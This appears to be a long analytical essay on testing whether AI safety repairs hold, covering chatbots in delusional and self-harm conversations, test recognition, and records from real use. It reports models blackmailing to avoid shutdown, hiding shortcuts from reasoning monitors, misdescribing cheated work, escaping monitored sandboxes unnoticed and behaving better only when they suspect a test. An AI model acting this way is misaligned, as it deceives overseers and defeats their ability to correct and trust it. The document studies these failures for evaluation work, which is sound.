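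The main problem with replaying old conversations is that they contain the old model's replies, so a replay can't show whether the new model would have reached the same point. Suppose the old medicines chatbot began treating the user as a fellow pharmacist in 10% of long conversations, and from then on gave dangerous advice in one reply in 100. The new version starts treating the user as a pharmacist in only 1% of conversations, but behaves just like the old one when the history already contains that assumption. Replaying the pharmacist conversations would show no improvement, although failures in real use would fall by about 90%. If the new version instead made the assumption more often than the old one, the same replays wouldn't show that failures had increased.

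In Mehta and colleagues' statistical model, the strongest accumulated influence on whether a chatbot endorsed a delusion was its own earlier endorsements, which roughly tripled the odds on average. Their effect took about 2.5 replies to fall by half, compared with less than half a reply for a user's delusional message. These figures describe patterns over time in the chats of 19 people, so they don't prove that one message caused the next. But they suggest that replaying such a chat, including the old model's replies, pushes the new model toward the old one's behavior.

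OpenAI found a smaller effect in ordinary traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply in users' conversations with GPT-5.2 and in users' conversations with GPT-5.4. Across 20 kinds of misbehavior, failure rates in the two sets differed by at most a factor of about 2.5. Mismatches between the test setup and the real product caused much larger errors. One misbehavior, in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, was 21 times as common in real use as the replays had predicted.

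That result may not hold for delusional spirals. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and a random sample of ordinary traffic probably contains few conversations where the earlier replies went badly wrong.

Outsiders can replay public chats instead of a vendor's private ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. With an average error of that size, outsiders could detect a tenfold fall in failures, but could not tell whether a chatbot barely meets its promised limit.

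To let the new model continue a recorded conversation, the tester also needs a simulated user for the remaining turns. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) points out that sending the original user's next messages doesn't work, because answers such as "yes" or "that one" stop making sense once the chatbot asks a different question. Continuing a recording avoids rerunning the early turns and starts from something a real person said. The tester has to decide how many turns to allow for the recorded replies to stop affecting the conversation.

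In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) found the first clearly concerning reply in each of 482 simulated conversations, replaced it with a safer one, and let the same chatbot continue both versions. Later replies were less concerning after the safer one, by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, and this difference had not measurably faded after five turns. A single bad reply left in the history could therefore make a repaired chatbot look slightly worse for five turns or more.

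### The same excerpt with more history

Moore and colleagues used replay tests to measure how a longer history affects a model. For DelusionEval, they cut transcripts into excerpts of up to 20 messages and kept 589 different histories from 18 people. Counting a history once for each behavior it tests gives 677 histories with 12,591 messages. The model replied to each user message in an excerpt, but every new test went back to the original transcript, so the model's replies never affected the rest of the conversation.

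The 16 behaviors include five kinds of sycophancy, such as attributing grand significance to the user's ideas. Four are delusional, and three concern the relationship with the user, such as expressing romantic interest. Two involve facilitating violence or self-harm. The last two, discouraging violence and discouraging self-harm, are desirable, so a low score on them is bad.

To test the effect of length, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 conversation excerpts preceded by up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation. With the excerpt alone, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies to users who had expressed suicidal thoughts. With 350 earlier messages, or about 175 turns, it failed in 41.1%. A test limited to short excerpts would therefore have understated the failure rate in long conversations.

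The size of that increase is uncertain. The self-harm test used 40 excerpts from six people, and only excerpts with 350 earlier messages available counted toward the second figure. Some of the 11-point rise may therefore come from differences between people who had such long conversations and those who didn't. The failure rate also covers every reply in an excerpt, including some that may not have needed to mention self-harm.

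A separate analysis supports the finding. Moore and colleagues adjusted for how often the earlier replies had already shown the behavior, because longer histories contain more bad replies for a model to imitate. Each additional 100 messages still raised the share of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and the share showing relationship behavior by about 6, and lowered the share that discouraged harm by about 4. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy or on facilitating harm. Outsiders can't repeat this test on the same conversations, because the researchers can't reliably remove all identifying information from the longer histories and so are not releasing them.

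Newer models did better on some behaviors and worse on others. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm in 70.0% of replies to the short excerpts, up from 30.0% for GPT-4o. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite endorsed delusions in 61.9% of replies, compared with 47.7% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship behavior in 27.0% of replies, about twice the 13.6% of the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5. The small model Qwen3.5-9B had one of the lowest rates of delusional replies, yet it discouraged self-harm only 5.7% of the time. A vendor that reported only the fall in delusional replies for such a model would omit its most dangerous weakness.

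*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) also varied the length of the history. It tested chatbots with a scripted user who believed that reality was a computer simulation, at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116 turns. According to 404 Media, GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini had the highest risk scores and the lowest safety scores, while the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had lower risk scores and higher safety scores. The test uses a longer conversation than most, but it relies on one invented user.

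### Simulated users in distress

The audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, from February 2026, covered many more kinds of user in much shorter conversations. The researchers combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or getting permission for something risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of the resulting 30 users in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, 810 conversations in all. The researchers told it to provoke a failure without openly requesting instructions for harm. A conversation ended when the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed, or after ten turns. The median length was eight turns, so the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed in at least half of the conversations.

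A grader scored how concerning each reply was, from 1 to 10. Scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply with users who had symptoms of mania or psychosis. Some conversations worsened gradually, some went wrong right after the first turn, and in others the chatbot recovered after giving concerning replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02), and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer versions generally scored lower than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

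The rise over time could mean that the accumulated conversation made the chatbots less safe, as the replacement experiment suggests, or that the simulated user, whose task was to provoke a failure, pressed harder with every turn. The results also depend on which model plays the user and grades the conversation. When GPT-5 took over both roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 1.02 to 1.9, which was still the lowest of the nine. It is unclear whether the score rose because GPT-5 was a tougher user or a stricter grader.

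Clinicians who read 488 of the exchanges rated 80% of them as broadly plausible or genuine and only 1% as clearly artificial. Their scores for concerning behavior correlated at 0.49 with the grader's and 0.41 with one another's, so even experts often disagreed about what counts as a bad reply. Matthew Nour, who supervised the study, works for Microsoft, whose Copilot chatbot was not tested.

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, June 2026) isolated the effect of delusion on how chatbots respond to distress. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to invent 30 personas from features of 40 reported cases. Another model played these personas in 4,200 conversations of 16 turns with six chatbot models. The simulated user moved on a fixed schedule from casual chat to mild and then moderate distress, and talked about self-harm or harming others in the last four turns. Each delusional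 conversation had a matching control in which the same persona was equally distressed but not delusional.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. In the last four turns, the small model Olmo 3 7B directed the user to help at least once in 66% of the control conversations but only 22% of the delusional ones, a threefold difference. The difference was larger when counted by reply. On one of the three schedules, 37.2% of its replies in control conversations directed the user to help, compared with 8.3% in delusional ones, a factor of 4.5. When the researchers asked the models to assess the user's distress, they still recognized it about as often in delusional conversations as in control ones.

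Aquilina and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that keeps accepting a delusional premise builds up "narrative debt" that makes it harder to intervene later. In the delusional conversations, longer runs of acceptance were associated with fewer interventions, but this is only a correlation. The design also can't separate the effect of a message coming late from the effect of its severity, because talk of harm always came in the last four turns. Changing how long the user spent in the earlier phases made no detectable difference. DelusionEval's test of length is more informative because it put more history before the same kind of message.

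The June study also shows that a repair can pass one test and fail another. Prompting four of the weaker models to assess the user's distress before replying cut the odds of a reply that enabled harm by 64% in the control conversations, but made almost no difference in the delusion conversations. A vendor that tested this repair only on ordinary distress could honestly report a large improvement. The study cautions that the simulated users reacted to each reply, so conversations with and without a given repair diverged. It recommends replaying frozen conversation histories for a cleaner comparison.

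### Failures that build up across conversations

The 19 people in Mehta and colleagues' study each held about 250 separate conversations, which averaged about 80 messages. If a chatbot has a memory, a failure can build up over many conversations even if none of them is very long.

Suppose the medicines chatbot keeps notes on each user, and these affect it as much as earlier turns would. A user who has 30 ten-turn conversations then faces the same 2% risk as one who has a single 300-turn conversation, with no risk in the first ten conversations. A tester who opens a new account for each conversation will never see the failure, even if every test conversation looks exactly like a real one. The tester should count each account as one trial and calculate the hazard by conversation or by week of use. A 95% chance of seeing a failure would take 150 accounts with 30 conversations each.

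Timing can also matter. OpenAI's safety summaries last for a limited time, so 30 conversations in one afternoon may not have the same effect as 30 spread over two months. A vendor could speed up such a test by writing these summaries directly into test accounts, but an outsider usually has to build up the history one conversation at a time.

Memory could make a chatbot safer, as OpenAI's summaries are meant to, but a note can also repeat a delusion as fact. When Aquilina and colleagues had the four weaker models summarize the conversation before each reply, the odds that these models directed the user to help fell by 39%. Adding notes can therefore change the failure rate, but the result doesn't show that OpenAI's summaries are harmful, because the summaries tested covered a single conversation and had no specific safety purpose.

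Neither DelusionEval nor the audit of nine chatbots included memory, and *Screen Before You Serve* reports that its simulations didn't test data that persists between sessions. Transcripts of recorded conversations have the same gap because they usually omit the notes the chatbot had when it replied.

### Many short sessions or a few long ones

Suppose a tester can run 45,000 turns with the chatbot whose hazard is zero for the first 100 turns. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one failure in two cases. In the first, every conversation has a hazard of 1 in 10,000 per turn after turn 100. In the second, only one scenario in 20 is dangerous, with a hazard of 1 in 500 per turn after turn 100, so the average hazard at turn 101 is also 1 in 10,000.

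| Plan | Every scenario equally risky | One scenario in 20 dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 2,250 conversations of 20 turns | 0% | 0% |
| 450 of 100 turns | 0% | 0% |
| 225 of 200 turns | 89% | 87% |
| 150 of 300 turns | 95% | 92% |
| 45 of 1,000 turns | 98% | 85% |

If all scenarios are equally risky, longer conversations are always better because less of the budget goes to the safe early turns. If the risk varies by scenario, very long conversations cover too few scenarios. With 45 conversations, there is a 10% chance that none uses a dangerous scenario.

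Long conversations also cost more per turn, because the model reads the whole history before each reply. One 300-turn conversation has as many turns as fifteen 20-turn conversations, but the model reads about 14 times as much text unless it reuses earlier processing. Moore and colleagues spent $3,479 on all models, including the cost of grading. Of that, $1,854 went to GPT-5.4, which they used for their tests of conversation length.

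The tester doesn't know when in a conversation the failure becomes more likely, so it makes sense to start with a few dozen conversations as long as those of heavy users, each with a different scenario. If the replies start to get worse around turn 100, the tester can save several conversations at that point and continue each one many times, much as splitting methods copy partial answers. This avoids regenerating the early turns, but the continuations of one conversation are not independent trials.

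To check the vendor's overall limit, the tester should match the lengths of real conversations. A sample of 30,000 medicines conversations with that mix of lengths would include about 300 long ones and take 387,000 turns, fewer than the 600,000 turns of the 20-turn test. In the example, the sample would have a more than 99% chance of containing a failure. If none of the 30,000 conversations contained a failure, the tester could be 95% confident that the overall failure rate was below 1 in 10,000, but the rate in 300-turn conversations could still be as high as 1%. A tester who is worried about the heaviest users needs extra long conversations, and must give them less weight when calculating the overall rate.

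## Repairs that hold only under test

A test can include enough conversations, run them long enough and grade them accurately, and still make a repair look more complete than it is. The repair may cover only inputs like those in the test. The harmful behavior may continue in a form that the test doesn't detect. Or the model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it does with real users.

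More conversations of the same kind don't help with any of these problems. Suppose a tester starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the medicines chatbot is unrepaired, a 40% chance that the repair is real, and a 10% chance that the repair works only under test. A very large test with no failures nearly rules out an unrepaired chatbot. But both kinds of repair would produce that result, so the odds stay at four to one in favor of a real repair. That leaves a 20% chance that the repair fails in real use, and more clean conversations wouldn't lower it.

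### Training on cases like the test

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models across the industry, including its own, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional ethical dilemmas. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this.

The researchers first tried training on more dilemmas of the same kind. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on answers that did nothing unethical. They also tried training on ordinary chats in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved, averaged over three kinds of test dilemma.

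| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that avoid the misconduct | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also reason about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More dilemmas with answers of that kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

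On this test, training on advice did no better than training on the largest set of similar dilemmas, though it took far less text. Anthropic's automated audit looks for misbehavior in a wider range of situations. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior in that audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Kutasov and colleagues call the narrow training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without making it much rarer.

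Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on dilemmas similar to those in a blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. That result was accurate, but it was a poor guide to the model's behavior in situations far from those dilemmas, where it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with broader methods.

Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught the model reasons as well as correct actions. The most important step in preparing the advice was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories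 weren't about blackmail.

Anthropic designed both the training and the audit, and the audit covers only a limited set of situations. Still, the comparison is good evidence that two repairs can look equally successful on one test and differ on another.

Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly on the test cases when the problem is narrow, such as one trick for getting around a model's training. But if the medicines vendor trains its chatbot only on questions of the form "Can I take A with B?", the chatbot may get a perfect score on new questions of that form while most of its failures continue on other kinds of questions.

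### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault. They suspected a switch that signaled to the computer the position of a turntable, which moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. AECL changed the switch mechanism and how the machine checked it. The company then said its analysis showed that safety had improved at least 100,000-fold, although it admitted to the American regulator that it could only suspect what had caused the accident.

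Four of the six overdoses came after that change. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported an injury in December 1985, AECL replied that the machine could not have caused it. In March and April 1986, two patients in Tyler, Texas, received fatal overdoses because of a software error that appeared only when an operator corrected the treatment settings within about eight seconds. After the first overdose, AECL's engineers examined the machine and found nothing wrong, so the hospital put it back into use. After the second, the hospital's physicist and the operator reproduced the fault by entering the data as quickly as an experienced operator would. A different software error caused another overdose at Yakima in January 1987. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass through a routine, and on that pass the software skipped a safety check.

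AECL's calculation covered one suspected fault, but the company's claim sounded as if it applied to the whole machine. Removing a cause completely can't reduce the total risk by more than that cause's share of it. For the whole machine to become 100,000 times safer, the switch would have had to account for at least 99.999% of the risk. Even the medicines vendor's much more modest tenfold claim requires that whatever the vendor repaired caused at least 90% of the failures.

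### Behavior that moves out of view

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this text for signs of misconduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to get a good score without doing the task as intended. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

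Penalizing a model in training makes it more likely to do whatever avoids the penalty. If the penalty is on its reasoning, the model can avoid it by not taking a shortcut, or by taking the shortcut without writing about it. Google gives this case as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

How much the model's conduct improved depends on whether the percentages are shares of all the shortcuts it took or of all tasks. If they are shares of shortcuts, then of every 100 shortcuts before the penalty, the model mentioned about 89 and hid 11. Afterward, it would have mentioned about 35 and hidden 20. The total would have fallen by about 46%, not 61%, and hidden shortcuts would have risen by more than three-quarters. If the percentages are shares of all tasks, the total could have risen. For example, if the model had openly taken shortcuts in 20% of tasks before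 the penalty, its overall shortcut rate would have gone from about 31% to 44%.

In both cases, a tester who counted only the shortcuts the model openly discussed would report a 61% improvement. To measure the hidden ones, the tester would have to check the work itself, regardless of what the model wrote about it.

A model's description of its own work can also hide a failure. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) describes running a new cheating benchmark on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, and it almost never cheated on most tasks. The runs that the grader flagged as cheating looked at first like grading errors, because the model described its solutions as legitimate. But the numbers in its code differed from those it had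 described in ways that mattered. A tester who dismissed those flags would have recorded an even lower rate.

The medicines vendor could cause a similar shift by accident. If the training grader flags only replies that call a dangerous drug combination safe, the chatbot may learn to say instead that many people take both drugs without trouble.

A better criterion is what a user who relied on the reply would probably do. The tester should also measure related behaviors before and after the repair, such as how often the chatbot gives doses or discourages people from seeing a doctor. If one of these gets worse as the target behavior improves, the failure may have taken another form. This check covers only the forms the tester thought to measure, so someone should also read a random sample of replies the grader passed.

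Detecting displaced behavior is getting harder in AI agents, which take actions as well as writing replies. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, reports on an experiment in which the UK AI Security Institute told models to escape a weakly protected simulated environment. A monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards turned off, refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly every attempt that required the most complex actions. The experiment tested whether the model could escape unnoticed when told to, so it doesn't show how often the model would do so unasked.

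### When the model recognizes the test

Test recognition occurs when a model infers that it is being tested. The clue might be a scenario that is too tidy, a user who gives exactly the relevant facts, or a temptation that seems planted. A model can also recognize a test from its training data, since published tests end up on the internet. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training predated Anthropic's report on the blackmail dilemmas, so the models could not have learned about them beforehand.

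Recognizing a test matters only if it changes the behavior being measured. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), another LessWrong post, separates the ability to recognize a test from "evaluation invariance", the degree to which a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If the medicines chatbot recognized every test but gave the same advice it gives to users, its test results would be valid.

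Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5's cybersecurity skills with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. In simulated repeats, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found that the model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

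A test failure remains important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend against accepting a vendor's argument that failures don't count if the model thought nobody real was involved. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people, so its stated belief in a simulation was a poor excuse. A clean result from a model that suspects a test deserves more caution, because we would also expect good behavior from a model that behaves well only when watched.

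### A 92% reduction and a suspicious model

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to figures accompanying Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model showed unwanted behavior in 3.1% of scenarios testing whether it would overstep limits set on it, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. This 92% reduction is too large to be chance, since even 32 scenarios, the fewest that can produce a rate of 3.1%, would be enough to show it.

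In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported results from the institute's own tests of models before release. In one test, as 凤凰网 reports, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated.

It is tempting to conclude that the improvement isn't real. But the two figures come from different tests, and neither says how the model behaves when it suspects nothing. If s is the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, then:

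measured rate = s × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose that s was also 96% in Anthropic's scenarios, meaning the model suspected a test in all but 4% of them. If suspicion makes no difference, the model oversteps its limits 3.1% of the time whether or not it suspects a test, and the repair is as good as it looks. If all the unwanted behavior came from the 4% of scenarios in which it suspected nothing, its rate there was 3.1/4, or about 78%, twice the overall rate for Mythos 5. If it misbehaved only when it suspected a test, its rate in that 4% was zero. The two figures are consistent with all three possibilities, so they can't settle whether the repair worked.

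On the same assumption, the figures do show that the rate is no higher than about 3.2% when the model suspects a test. The repair would then be well supported for any real use in which the model is equally suspicious, as it may sometimes be. But nobody can calculate from these figures how the model behaves with users it takes to be real.

The 96% is also less damaging than it sounds. A model can consider whether a conversation is a test without believing that it is one, or believe it without acting on that belief. Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to capturing whether the model acts on it. An investigator examines the model's internal activity for each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores how far awareness of a test shaped a real choice. According to cheema, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.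 But awareness could have made those choices safer or more reckless, and cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic says almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect.

The results for Opus 5.5 are weak evidence that the repair is real. It overstepped its limits in 3.3% of Anthropic's scenarios, almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2, although awareness of being tested affected its choices less often in the audits. If that awareness were the main reason for the low rates, one might expect Opus 5.5 to do worse than Mythos 5.2. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the awareness scores come from the audits, not from these scenarios.

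UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive of the models they compared after the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the evaluation. UK AISI had raised the same doubt about an earlier test, in which two Claude models made no unprompted attempts to sabotage safety research.

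News coverage can make such a result sound more general than it is. The headline of Kovacs (2026), *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, has no qualification, but the summary below it limits the finding to controlled testing.

### Comparing behavior with and without signs of a test

The most direct way to learn whether recognition matters is to change how much a scenario looks like a test and keep everything else the same. peralice did this with Fable 5.2, which according to Anthropic is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with added safeguards against misuse. The task tempted models to cheat. In half of the comparison, peralice added a line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave.

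| | Fable 5.1 cheated | Fable 5.2 cheated | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 40% |
| With the line | 53% | 7% | 87% |

The line announcing the test made little difference to the older model but cut the newer one's cheating by about four-fifths. A vendor whose test included a similar line would report more than twice the improvement found without it. Even without the line, the newer model cheated less than the older one, so the improvement doesn't depend entirely on announcing the test openly.

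This small experiment used one task and one added line and took a couple of days, and its author calls the findings very tentative. It measured cheating, not overstepping limits, so its percentages can't be applied to Anthropic's scenarios. The added line might also have hinted that conduct matters, in which case the model was following an implied instruction. A tester could check this by running the task with a line that asks for honest work without mentioning a test, and again with a neutral line of the same length.

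Even in a well-designed comparison, the model may suspect a test when there is no obvious sign of one. If Fable 5.2 was already suspicious in some runs without the line, its rate when it suspects nothing could be higher than 34%. Adding a line that says the situation is real doesn't solve this, because real users seldom say so and the line might look like part of a test.

The other limit is the number of conversations needed. Suppose the medicines chatbot meets the promised maximum of 1 failure per 10,000 conversations when they look like tests, but still fails once per 1,000 when they don't. Detecting that difference takes about 10,600 conversations of each kind, as many as detecting the repair itself.

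A tester with the model's weights could also use activation steering, the technique Angell and colleagues used to make models refuse less often, to weaken the internal activity associated with recognizing a test. If failures then return, recognizing the test may have been suppressing them. But steering can also make a model less careful or less capable in general, so the tester would have to compare the results with those from steering of similar strength in unrelated directions.

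It is easier to read the model's reasoning and count failures separately for runs in which it mentions a test and runs in which it doesn't. This is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because the scenarios that lead a model to suspect a test may also be the ones most likely to elicit the harmful behavior. The method also depends on the model writing down its suspicions, which Anthropic says Mythos 5 didn't always do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test recognition may be more common than the company believes.

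Written reasoning is also becoming less complete. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about six minutes for previously tested models. Noticing a test presumably takes much less thought than solving one of these problems. In the same tests, recent models were also better than older ones at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

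Google described Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning in its safety report as harder to monitor than that of past models but still legible and informative, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). The model also wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. A model that writes this is easier to check than one that has stopped mentioning it, so if a new version voices this suspicion less often, that is not by itself an improvement.

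### New questions, rewordings and real conversations

An unseen test set consists of questions that neither the vendor's engineers nor the model has had access to. It prevents the vendor from training on the exact questions, especially if someone else keeps them. But if the new questions are of the same kind as the training questions, the test may not reveal that a repair is narrow. In Anthropic's experiments, the training dilemmas were similar in structure to the test dilemmas but not copies of them, and the test was still misleading.

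The unseen set therefore has to include different kinds of situation. For the medicines chatbot, that might mean a carer asking on someone else's behalf, or a request to plan a week's meals and tablets. Nobody can list every kind, so a perfect score supports the repair only for situations reasonably like those in the set. A wide-ranging audit that finds nothing is weak evidence unless the same method has found behaviors that researchers planted in other models.

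Unseen test questions also become less reliable with reuse. Once an outsider has sent them to the vendor's servers, the vendor could save them and train on them. Even without training on them, a vendor that tries several repairs and keeps whichever scores best will gradually fit the repair to the test. Replacing the questions every time is expensive when a test needs 30,000 conversations.

Testing with paraphrases takes less work. The tester rewords questions that the repaired model answers safely, keeping their meaning, and checks whether failures return. If they do, the repair depended on the wording. Changing an incidental detail can be just as revealing. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in a test dilemma had a name other than Claude, which suggested that its safety training was partly tied to that name. But because paraphrases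 keep the meaning of the original question, they can miss failures that occur when the user doesn't ask it. A chatbot could answer every rewording of "Can I take A with B?" safely and still fail when a user never asks about the combination.

Conversations drawn from real use include situations that no tester would think of, and they contain fewer signs of a test. But an outsider can rarely get recent ones, and conversations recorded with the old version include its replies, which can influence the new version. Anything the tester adds, such as a simulated user or a stand-in for a missing tool, can make the conversation look artificial again. Conversations from before a new feature also can't show how people will use it. Records collected after the release are a further check, because the vendor is then observing real use instead of imitating it.

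### Evidence about the cause

Knowing why a failure happened can give evaluators reason to expect a repair to work in situations that nobody has tested. If the medicines chatbot gave bad advice because the vendor had loaded an outdated table of drug interactions, replacing the table should prevent the failures however users phrase their questions, and whether or not the model recognizes that it is being tested.

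The blackmail had no such obvious cause, and Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded the blackmail. It might have been a side effect of training for other skills. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes many stories about dangerous AIs.

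They concluded that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible for the blackmail. At the time, nearly all of that training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools, while the blackmail scenarios gave it tools. Consistent with this, adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the training chats produced a small but significant improvement, even though the model never needed the tools. Behavior also improved during later reinforcement learning (training by reward), which counted against the idea that such training had been encouraging the blackmail.

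This is stronger support for a repair than a low score alone, because the explanation predicted improvements on dilemmas unlike the training material, but it doesn't prove what caused the blackmail. Good examples might reduce blackmail whatever its original cause, just as a warning in the system prompt might stop the medicines chatbot from giving dangerous advice that it learned from bad data. The experiments also used mostly small and medium-sized models from one company. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't fully explain why several of their methods work, and that Opus 4.5's score of zero on the blackmail tests doesn't rule out harmful actions in other situations.

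## Records from real use

When a repaired system fails in real use, the failure can leave a record. These records avoid the artificial conditions of a test and can cover far more conversations. If a vendor accurately graded all 100,000 conversations its medicines chatbot has each day, it would find about 100 failures a day at the old rate and about 10 at the promised limit. One day of records would therefore be enough to tell the two rates apart, which would take an outside tester weeks. However, users will already have suffered the failures by the time anyone counts them.

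### What a usable record contains

A failure rate calculated from real use requires a count of failures and a count of exposures, the occasions on which a failure could have happened. The definition of a failure has to stay the same throughout, and someone has to know how likely a failure is to enter the record. Then:

failure rate = recorded failures / (exposures × chance of detection)

Complaint records usually show only how many failures were reported. Suppose the unrepaired medicines chatbot fails 100 times a day and users report 2% of the failures, which makes 60 complaints in a 30-day month. The vendor then announces a repair that does nothing. Bad publicity has driven away a fifth of the users, so there are now 80 failures a day. The press has also moved on, so users report only 0.5% of them. Monthly complaints fall by 80%, from 60 to 12, although each conversation is as dangerous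 as before.

Complaints can also rise when failures have fallen. If a repair halves the number of failures but news coverage makes users four times as likely to report each one, complaints double.

### Waymo and the school buses of Austin

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta while students were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, opened an investigation on October 17. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists only this incident, known from a media report. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

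The school district in Austin, Texas, discovered that Waymo vehicles were illegally passing its buses only when news from Atlanta prompted it to review footage from its bus cameras, which it had installed on all 519 buses in 2024. Its drivers had reported nothing about Waymo, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, so a record based on their reports would have shown no violations. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated November 20, counts 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week.

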